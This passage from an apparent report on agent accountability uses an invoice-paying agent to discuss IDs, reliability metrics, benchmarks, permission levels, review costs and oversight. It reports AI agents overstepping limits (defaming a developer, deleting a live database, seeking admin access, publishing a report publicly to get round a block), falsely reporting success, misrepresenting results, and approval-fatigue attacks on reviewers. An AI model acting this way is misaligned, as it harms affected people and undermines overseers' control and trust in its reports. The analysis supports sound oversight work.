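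Shambaugh's account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the agent as "of unknown ownership", and for a time it kept working on GitHub. In mid-February the operator came forward but stayed anonymous. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" and had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, while rotating between several AI models. It also reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh and said they had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator then deleted the virtual machine and the server, and quotes Shambaugh as saying that "No one company had the full picture of what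 this AI was doing".

Both kinds of identification failed here. GitHub had an account name with no public link to a person, and each model's provider could have seen only part of the agent's work. With the machine gone, it would also be hard to show that a later account belonged to the same agent. Even the claim that an agent wrote the post rests largely on the word of an anonymous operator. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls it an "alleged" AI agent, and notes that on Moltbook, a social network for agents, much of the activity clearly came from humans posing as them. People can therefore attribute their own actions to agents, as well as the reverse. Separate credentials would help only partly, because in the scheme South and colleagues propose, the owner controls the agent's keys and could presumably still post under its name.

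A confidential register might have helped Shambaugh more than any of this. He needed somebody to receive his complaint and switch the agent off, and an intermediary that knew the operator could have arranged that in a day without making the operator's name public. This assumes the operator would have registered. Someone running an experiment in good faith might have done so, particularly if GitHub had required it, but someone who wanted to harass a maintainer would have opened an ordinary account and pretended to be human.

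If the operator had registered, the ID would have shown who had to answer for the agent, but not how much control that person had over what it wrote. IDs in general have this weakness. In a company, a junior employee who registered the invoice agent could become a moral crumple zone, with their name on every payment. Chan and colleagues allow an ID to link to several parties, such as the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its actions and the company that employs them both. The invoice agent's ID should therefore name the firm as principal and record separately who chose its settings and who can cancel its authority. Otherwise the bank will send its questions about the €40,000 to someone who couldn't change the agent's limits or switch it off.

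## Showing that the agent is reliable enough for the task

A credential can prove that an agent belongs to the invoice firm, but not that it pays invoices correctly. The owner needs separate evidence of that before the first payment, because some of the losses will fall on suppliers who never agreed to the arrangement. The owner can't reasonably accept the risk on anyone else's behalf without a rough idea of how often the agent fails, and how badly. An owner who has that information can keep money in reserve, have somebody check the riskiest payments, or decide not to use the agent.

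A developer can measure its agent's reliability more easily than a buyer can, because it can run the same agent thousands of times before selling it. Buyers can fairly ask for the results. A developer that has none has chosen not to test the agent, and that choice may count against it in a negligence claim.

People can hire bookkeepers without anything like this because a bookkeeper who reads an invoice correctly on Monday will almost always read the same invoice correctly on Tuesday, and one who is confused will usually ask. It isn't safe to assume either of these things about an agent.

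### What reliability consists of

Most tests of agents measure how often agents succeed on average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves out most of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. The paper divides reliability into four parts and proposes twelve measures. For each part, the table adds a test that the invoice firm could run.

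| Part | Question | A test for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions? | Give it the same invoice five times. |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Reword the instruction, change the date format, or let the bank's server time out. |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Ask how sure it is about each payment, then compare the answers with the results. |
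| Severity of failure | How much harm does it do when it fails? | Record every breach of the firm's rules and what it cost. |

Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in consistency. Suppose each gets 90 per cent of the test invoices right. The first always succeeds on the same 90 per cent and always fails on the rest, which are all handwritten. The second has a 90 per cent chance of success on every invoice. The firm can use the first agent right away by giving the handwritten invoices to an employee, but any payment the second agent makes might be wrong.

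A measure called pass^k distinguishes the erratic agent from the steady one. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k succeed is p^k. The erratic agent therefore scores 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, for five attempts and 35 per cent for ten, while the steady agent scores 90 per cent for any number of attempts.

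Developers often prefer to report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For the erratic agent, that chance is 99.999 per cent over five attempts. Pass@k is a sensible measure for finding a mathematical proof, where someone can check the attempts and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit payments, because a firm can't make five and then choose which one counts.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that reports 90 per cent confidence in every payment, and gets 90 per cent of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the owner choose which payments to check.

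Severity can matter more than the error rate. An agent that makes two €50 mistakes a month costs the firm €100 a month. An agent that makes one €40,000 mistake in two years costs about €1,670 a month on average, even though it gets 9,599 of 9,600 invoices right. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity, and they keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster. The incidents they cite include one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

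### How 15 models did

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding something on the web and working with files. τ-bench imitates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the tools' formats, and made the tools fail in some runs.

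Two years of new models brought only a small improvement in overall reliability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents that could do a task often succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, even with random sampling turned off in the models that allowed it. Small differences in how servers carry out the calculations can still change an answer. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

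The agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many did noticeably worse when someone reworded the request. Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, so on GAIA's more open-ended tasks an agent's confidence was still a poor guide to which answers to check. The newest models broke the rules less often, and most violations were not severe. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for firms that want to automate payments.

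These results come from two sets of tasks and one way of connecting each model to its tools, and developers have released stronger models since. The tests also leave out deliberate attacks, so a good score would not show that an agent can resist a forger. The answer key needs checking too. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks made the agents look better calibrated, because an agent that is right but marked wrong seems overconfident.

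### How many tests are enough

Suppose the invoice agent makes a mistake on 0.5 per cent of invoices. If the firm handles 400 invoices a month, it should expect an average of two mistakes a month. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a given month is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.995^400).

In practice the owner has to estimate the error rate. If an agent gets 300 test invoices right in a row, the owner can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent, because an agent with a rate of 1 per cent would do this only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300). But an agent with an error rate of 0.5 per cent would pass the same test 22 per cent of the time, and would then make two mistakes a month.

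As a rule of thumb, if an agent makes no mistakes in n tests, we can have 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a mistake, or seven and a half months of invoices. If the agent makes one mistake, the number rises to about 4,700. The firm can avoid the wait by running the agent on last year's 4,800 invoices without letting it pay any of them.

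This arithmetic assumes that the mistakes are independent and that the test invoices resemble future ones, neither of which is quite true. If the agent misreads one supplier's layout, it will probably misread every invoice from that supplier. For mistakes of this kind, 3,000 invoices from 60 suppliers are closer to 60 tests than to 3,000.

Forgeries are harder to test for because they are rare. If one invoice in 1,000 is forged, a test on 3,000 invoices will include about three forgeries, and an agent that misses half of all forgeries has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. The firm needs a separate test with several hundred forged invoices, though that test will cover only the kinds of forgery that somebody thought to include.

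Testing alone is an impractical way to show that an error rate is very low. Rabanser and colleagues mention the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of thumb, proving by testing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aircraft engineers also analyse the design, and regulators require flight-critical software to behave deterministically. Nobody can yet analyse a language model in that way, so where a single failure would be ruinous, the firm has to limit what the agent can do.

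### What agents could do by late 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents do real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes the model that achieved it. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent.

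Average success has improved remarkably in 13 months, but the index doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on the same project, whether it could tell its good work from its bad, or how much a client would lose by relying on the bad work. Most freelance projects are also much harder than paying an invoice, so the result doesn't imply that the agent would get 59 per cent of payments wrong.

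The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise an October round with six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. People graded the results against the standard for a human employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it.

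One of the failures shows the risk of relying on an agent's own report. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented this as an important finding about the models' abilities. But Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

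*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round of Epoch's test, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Models also ranked their own output above better human work, which is a reason not to let an agent grade its own work. Epoch's test is closer to an ordinary job than most benchmarks, but it covers a single organisation with unusually demanding research tasks, and it measures the quality of the work rather than how consistently a model achieves it.

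The non-profit METR measures the length of the tasks that agents can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as how long a human expert needs for a task that the model should complete half the time. It isn't how long an agent can work alone. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

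In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of 14 and a half hours, but an 80 per cent horizon of about one hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50 per cent horizon as about 12 hours after METR corrected its method in March, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test had become almost too easy for the best models. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

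The large drop between 50 and 80 per cent matters for the invoice firm, which needs something more like 99.9. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The formula that METR (2026) uses does show how quickly the horizon shrinks. The horizon at success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

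where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With the February figures, β is about 0.53, and the formula gives a 99 per cent horizon of about nine seconds. That is an extrapolation far beyond the data, and the true figure could be very different. But a model that can often do a day and a half of skilled work may still be unable to do two minutes of it almost every time.

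The average also doesn't show how results vary between individual tasks. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it was partly like the steady agent and partly like the erratic one.

Statisticians have also questioned what a horizon means. Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a model's horizon can grow from three minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly change how fast they double.

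Real work is messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data on its own work and 177 times the figure from Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The comparison is rough because he derived the 26.7 hours from a different index, but a gap one-tenth as large would still matter to an employer.

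METR has itself been moving towards messier tasks. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

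The owner can't tell from any of these numbers whether the invoice agent is good enough. METR points out that solving 1,000 one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Likewise, paying the month's invoices is a task of a couple of minutes done 400 times. It matters more to the owner that the agent hardly ever gets a short task wrong than that it has a longer horizon. The only way to find out how often it makes mistakes is to test it on the firm's own invoices.

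### Two weeks with agents in a live setting

Benchmarks usually test an agent on one task for one person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents have email accounts, lasting memory and several people writing to them. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, the program that was probably behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5. Each agent had its own virtual machine, where it could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, and many tried to make them fail.

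The study describes 11 cases. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions on their own systems, and used up resources in loops with no natural end. Some accepted a false identity, and unsafe habits spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task that it had not finished. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

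The agents also resisted some attempts, including requests to tamper with data and help fake an email. They were less independent than the title might suggest. Setting them up took a lot of human help, scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even after someone told them to act on their own.

The study doesn't show how often such failures happen, because the researchers were looking for examples and used agents with far more freedom than a sensible firm would allow. But one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, and a forger, who is also looking for weaknesses, needs to find only one. False reports of success are the most worrying failure for the invoice firm, because they mean the owner has to check the agent's work against the bank's records, not the agent's own summary.

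Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level 2 on a scale from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). An agent at this level can carry out a well-defined part of a job, but it can't reliably recognise when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a person. That ability requires level 3. Lacking it is a serious failure of predictability because many firms count on the agent to ask for help.

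The study concludes that the failures raise unresolved questions about delegated authority and responsibility for harm, and it calls for urgent attention from lawyers, policymakers and researchers. It does not decide who was at fault. By "responsibility" it means the accountability of people and institutions, and it does not claim that the agents are moral agents. The cases show why these questions are hard. When an agent obeys a stranger, its owner didn't give the order, and the model's provider may never have heard of the owner or the stranger.

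### Whether a reliable enough agent needs anyone to answer for it

Even a very reliable agent needs someone to answer for it, because someone has to decide that it is reliable enough, and for what. An error rate that is fine for €90 invoices may be unacceptable for the payroll. The decision can also go out of date when the firm replaces the model or a supplier changes its invoices, which is one reason Rabanser and colleagues want repeated testing. They insist that reliability is necessary for putting an agent to work but not sufficient, since an agent can reliably do something its user doesn't want.

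Even a low error rate also produces many errors at scale. If 1,000 firms each pay 400 invoices a month with an agent that errs once in 10,000 payments, about 40 payments will go wrong every month. A supplier waiting for one of those payments needs somebody to call, however rare the mistake was. Commercial aviation is a better comparison than the calculator. It is among the most reliable technologies, and it became so partly through certification, incident reports and investigations, all of which require people to answer for what happened.

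The claim is partly right about blame, since a careful owner may deserve none when a good agent fails. As the agent improves, the owner's duties shift from checking every payment towards keeping the evidence of its reliability up to date and correcting mistakes.

An opposite worry is that reliability makes people careless. An employee who approves about 400 invoices a month from an agent with a 0.5 per cent error rate sees about two bad ones a month. If the error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, the employee sees one every two and a half months, after about 1,000 good ones, and may well have stopped reading by then. Suppose the employee caught 90 per cent of the mistakes before the improvement and none after it. The firm's losses would double, from one wrong payment every five months to one every two and a half, even though the agent makes fewer mistakes.

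This doesn't have to happen. In the example, the improvement still helps as long as the employee catches more than half of the mistakes, so the outcome depends on how quickly attention falls. Unreliable systems can make people inattentive too. The Therac-25 operator ignored an important message because the machine had produced so many unimportant ones. Human checks are valuable when they work. Rabanser and colleagues think that programmers' review of AI-written code allowed coding assistants to spread before they were very reliable.

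The owner can measure the employee's attention by planting ten faulty invoices a month among the 400 real ones. The employee will then see a faulty one about every 40 invoices, which gives them a reason to keep reading, and the owner will learn what share they catch. If a careful employee catches only four out of ten, the most likely explanation is that 18 seconds per invoice is too short, and the owner is responsible for changing that.

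## Setting what the agent may do alone, with approval, or not at all

An agent can do harm while carrying out an order correctly, so good test results don't settle how much freedom it should have. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives an early example in which a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, which takes priority over obeying orders.

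Weld and Etzioni gave their agent two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint names something that the agent must never bring about, such as the loss of a file with no backup, and it overrides orders. A "restore" constraint covers tidying up, such as compressing files again after use, and orders override it. Before the agent adds a step to its plan, it compares the effects of that step with every dont-disturb constraint. If there is a conflict, it has four options:

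1. It can go ahead if the effect was already there and the step changes nothing.
2. If the harm occurs only under certain conditions, it can make sure that they don't hold.
3. It can make the effect harmless, for example by copying the file to tape before deleting it.
4. Otherwise it must drop the step and look for another way. If there is none, it refuses the order.

The invoice agent might have the constraint "never pay an account that the firm hasn't verified". If the owner then told it to clear all overdue bills by Friday, and one was payable to an unverified account, it could ask someone to verify the account or leave the bill unpaid.

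Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that the method works only if the agent knows everything relevant about its surroundings, nothing else changes them, and every action has predictable effects. An invoice agent doesn't know which invoices are forged. A language-model agent also doesn't check each step against a formal constraint unless someone builds software to do so. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. The most important limits therefore belong outside the agent, for instance at the bank, which can refuse a payment whatever the agent has decided.

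### Delegation and abdication

In *Computers in control*, Kuflik (1999) asks when handing authority to a computer is rational and when it is an irresponsible abdication. He argues that people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, whether human or computer, but can't give up "background-oversight" responsibility. They must check from time to time that the expert is still doing what they authorised, and be prepared to take the authority back.

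By this standard, an owner has abdicated if they never compare the payments with the bank's records or couldn't switch the agent off, but not merely because they don't look at every payment. Kuflik adds that people become more fallible if they rely on a program so heavily that they lose touch with the experience behind it. If nobody at the firm has handled an invoice for three years, the staff may not recognise a strange one when the agent refers it to them.

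Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, rejects three tempting rules. The first would keep computers from making any decision that people want to make themselves, but a program might diagnose an illness much better than a doctor who enjoys diagnosis. The second would reserve for people every decision they make more competently than computers, but it may be worth losing some competence to spare people dull or dangerous work. The third would keep computers from making any decision that people can't override. Moor argues that if computers drove far more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever people overrode them, there would be a strong moral case for removing the override.

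Moor's only absolute limit is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are. Whether they should make other decisions depends on how competent they have proved to be and on the consequences of using them. This is sensible, but the limit is harder to respect than it looks. An agent told to "keep costs down" has to decide how much a supplier's goodwill is worth. It in effect chooses the firm's values wherever the instruction leaves a gap, even though the owner never asked it to.

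### Five considerations

**The size of the possible harm** depends on what the agent has access to, and the worst case matters as well as the average. An agent limited to €5,000 per payment can still lose €100,000 in a day if it can make 20 payments. Agents may also try to use more access than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control when asked to set up read-only access to billing data.

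The principal has some control over **whether an action can be undone**. Weld and Etzioni noticed that most actions on a computer can be reversed, as when a compressed file is decompressed. A bank transfer can't be reliably reversed, but the firm can schedule payments for the next morning so that an employee has time to cancel a bad one. This safeguard often takes less work than requiring approval.

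It matters whether outsiders bear the losses an agent causes because they, like the firm's suppliers, never agreed to the risk. An owner who counts only the firm's own losses will give the agent too much freedom.

A firm will find mistakes sooner if **someone can check the result**. It can compare last week's payments with purchase orders in minutes, but it can't easily check whether the agent was right to reject a supplier's explanation for a late delivery. For that, it may have to rely on the agent's stated reasons, which are sometimes wrong. Checking afterwards helps only if the mistake can still be corrected.

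**Whether people owe the decision to one another** differs from the other questions because a more reliable agent doesn't change the answer. Kuflik's examples are choosing a gift for a friend and doing the daily crossword, which lose their purpose if a computer does them. A more serious case is advance care planning, in which people record how they want doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (Sim and Choo, 2026) draws on research in which participants tried prototypes of an agent that would represent their values in this planning. They asked whether it would make *their* decision or the *right* decision, and they preferred agents with narrow, clearly defined roles. An agent that departed from someone's wishes would have failed that person even if its choice was medically better.

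This last consideration has limits, since nobody has a right to have a human read their invoice. But when an employee is losing their job, an agent may prepare the figures, and the employee can reasonably expect a person to make the decision and explain it, since a person can be questioned and can change their mind.

### Grading the permission

An agent's permission can be partial or conditional. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) separates three things that are easy to confuse. The tools an agent has determine what it can do. A grant delegates part of the user's authority to it under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive action or of an extension to the grant.

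The invoice agent's grant already limits what it may do, how much it may pay at once (€5,000) and how long it may act. The owner could add a daily limit of €20,000. Approvals need a time limit too. Suppose the owner approves a payment on Monday, the supplier cancels the order on Wednesday, and the agent sends the payment on Friday. The agent would then be using an approval for an order that had been cancelled. Zhou and Zhang therefore want systems to check an agent's authority again when its action takes effect.

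How independently an agent works is separate from what it may do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the role left to the user. The last column applies them to the invoice firm.

| Level and user's role | What the user does | At the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and decides, and calls on the agent for help | An employee pays the invoices and asks the agent to find the matching orders. |
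| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The agent handles domestic invoices and the employee handles foreign ones. |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent plans the month's payments and asks which suppliers can wait. |
| 4. Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs consent | The agent pays small invoices and asks about large ones. |
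| 5. Observer | Watches the logs and can switch the agent off | The agent pays everything. |

The developer chooses an agent's level, which doesn't measure the agent's ability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or safely let a weak one run alone if its only tool is a calculator. The same agent can therefore work at different levels for different tasks. The developer also has to choose again when the agent gets a new tool, which is why *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that state an agent's highest permitted level and lapse when its tools or surroundings change.

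A high level of autonomy doesn't always mean high risk, and a lower level can seem safer than it is. If the employee clicks "approve" on everything, a level 4 agent is hardly safer than a level 5 one. A level 4 agent also has to recognise which actions are important enough to ask about, and it may get this wrong. A fixed rule, such as requiring approval above a set amount, doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

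*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a different scale, in which the right to delegate to other agents requires a higher level than the right to act. This makes sense because delegation can accidentally multiply authority. An agent can't pass on more authority than it has, but applying this rule to each helper separately isn't enough. If the invoice agent has €20,000 left for the day and gives each of four helpers a €20,000 limit, each helper stays within the rule, but together they could spend €80,000. They need to share one budget. Likewise, the agent can't meet a requirement for human approval by asking a second agent to approve.

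### When a review pays for itself

Suppose the invoice agent makes a mistake on 0.5 per cent of invoices, and the firm loses the full amount each time. On an average invoice of €900, the expected loss is €4.50. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of mistakes would save €3.60 of that, so a review that costs €3 is just worthwhile. In general, a review pays when the amount is greater than

cost of a review ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught).

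Here that is 3 ÷ (0.005 × 0.8), or €750. If the reviewer is tired and catches only 20 per cent of mistakes, it is 3 ÷ (0.005 × 0.2), or €3,000. A limit of €5,000 would make sense only for a reviewer who catches about 12 per cent.

The calculation shows which reviews are worth paying for. When the reviewer is tired, a €2,000 payment is just as risky as before, but the check on it is nearly worthless. It is therefore better to improve the check than to give the agent more freedom.

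At €30 an hour, €3 pays for six minutes, long enough to open the purchase order. Reviewing all 400 invoices this way would take 40 hours a month instead of two, so the firm has to choose, and reviewing fewer invoices can prevent more losses. Suppose the 100 largest invoices account for €250,000 of the monthly €360,000. An employee who reviews only those, and catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, saves €1,000 a month at a cost of €300. If the same employee reviews all 400, loses concentration and catches 20 per cent, the firm saves €360 at a cost of €1,200.

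The sum leaves out several things that could move the limit a long way:

- **Some invoices are riskier than others.** If 5 per cent of payments to changed bank accounts go wrong, a review of those pays above €75.
- **The loss may not be the full amount.** If suppliers return three-quarters of the money on average, the limit rises from €750 to €3,000. If a mistake also harms a supplier, the limit should fall.
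- **Reviewers stop good payments too.** If they wrongly hold one valid invoice in 100, and each delay costs a €200 fee, a review really costs €5 and the limit becomes €1,250.
- **A large loss can be ruinous.** The expected loss on a €40,000 invoice is only €200, but losing €40,000 at once could close a firm of twelve people. By the same arithmetic, a second reviewer who independently catches 80 per cent of what the first one misses pays above €3,750.
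- **Forgers adapt.** If they learn that nobody looks at payments below €750, they will ask for €740. The firm can respond with random checks and a monthly total for each supplier.

An agent may get around a limit on its own. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners decide what to permit, points out that agents are designed to look for another way when someone refuses a request. Anthropic describes a case at its own company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An invoice agent that isn't allowed to pay €9,000 might try two payments of €4,500, so the limit should apply to the total owed.

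### How well people check agents

The share of errors that reviewers catch is the least certain number in the calculation, and recent evidence suggests it can be very low. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission to act. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude shows them, so they do object when they have something they can judge.

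Anthropic also commissioned a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Adding the testers' refusals would have stopped only six more.

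Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the checker the default, so it had an interest in them. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so a bookkeeper looking after the firm's money should do better than 13.6 per cent. The decline over a session is more worrying for the invoice firm, because an employee who approves 400 payments will face the same monotony.

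An automated check costs so little that it would be worth running on almost every invoice, and fatigue doesn't affect it. But a checker built to catch dangerous commands may be bad at spotting forged invoices, so the firm would have to test it on those separately. Even after improvements, Anthropic's checker missed 7 per cent of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research made on it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

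People who review an agent's work carefully may still be careless about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than the others, so a warning about fraud may not be enough to keep an employee alert. The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own habits and can't show how many harmful actions they let through.

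Poor approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. A useful request to approve an invoice would put "This account is new" above the amount rather than just ask whether to proceed.

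An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to give reviewers a harmless-looking summary. A forger might send 30 trivial queries before the forged invoice. If the employee approves all of them, the owner shouldn't conclude that the agent has earned a higher limit, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust, as *Let the Agent Do It?* warns.

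In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people should do more of their oversight before the agent acts. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved each reply, she would lose the time she hoped to save, and if she looked only at overall patterns, she would notice a breach of confidence too late. They suggest that she write down her rules, her values and when the agent must ask her, and that she later inspect what it did and revise the rules.

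Yan's experiment shows how this can go wrong. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second ruled only on the actions that an automated reviewer passed to them. The third wrote a rule in advance for each of four categories, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never".

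| Method | Share of excessive actions blocked | Average number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18 |
| Automated review first | 54% | 10 |
| Rules written in advance | 40% | 11 |

The people who wrote rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. That postponed the decision, and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Writing the rules may have made them feel safe, though the study wasn't designed to find out why. They may also have wanted some of these actions, since nearly everyone in all three groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The difference between the second and third groups could have been due to chance once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

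This doesn't refute Baum and colleagues, who also want people to inspect the results and improve the rules, which nobody could do in a session of about 11 minutes. But a rule that only tells the agent to ask leaves all the work to a person who may be tired by then. The owner of the invoice firm should decide as much as possible in advance and keep the requests few:

| Task | Permission | Main reason |
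|---|---|---|
| Match invoices with orders, and hold suspicious ones | Alone | An employee can release a held payment, and the worst result is a late fee. |
| Pay up to €750 to a verified account, within a monthly total per supplier | Alone, with random checks | Reviewing every payment would cost more than it saved. |
| Pay more than €750 | With approval | An alert reviewer saves more than the review costs. |
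| Pay a new or changed account, whatever the amount | With approval, after a call to a number the firm already had | Forgers rely on this step, and the firm may never recover the money. |
| Choose which supplier goes unpaid when cash is short | Not at all, though it may prepare the figures | The firm owes the supplier a decision from someone who can answer for it. |
| Change its own limits or the list of verified accounts | Not at all | All the other limits depend on these. |

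### Agents that refuse to break the law

All these limits protect the firm and its suppliers from the agent. They don't protect anyone from a dishonest owner, who can remove them. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, worry about agents that are loyal to their principals and obey the law only when it suits the principal's interests. They call these "AI henchmen" and compare them to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. They argue as follows:

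1. People obey the law partly from fear of punishment and partly from respect for it, so some of them refuse illegal orders even when they could get away with obeying.
2. An agent that is merely loyal would not refuse. A government staffed by such agents would be more prone to abuse and tyranny.
3. Making the principal liable afterwards is a weak safeguard where it matters most, because officials and the state often have legal immunity.
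4. Language models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability, so nobody has to translate the law into computer code.
5. So in high-stakes settings, above all in government, the law should place duties on agents directly and require developers to design agents that obey them.

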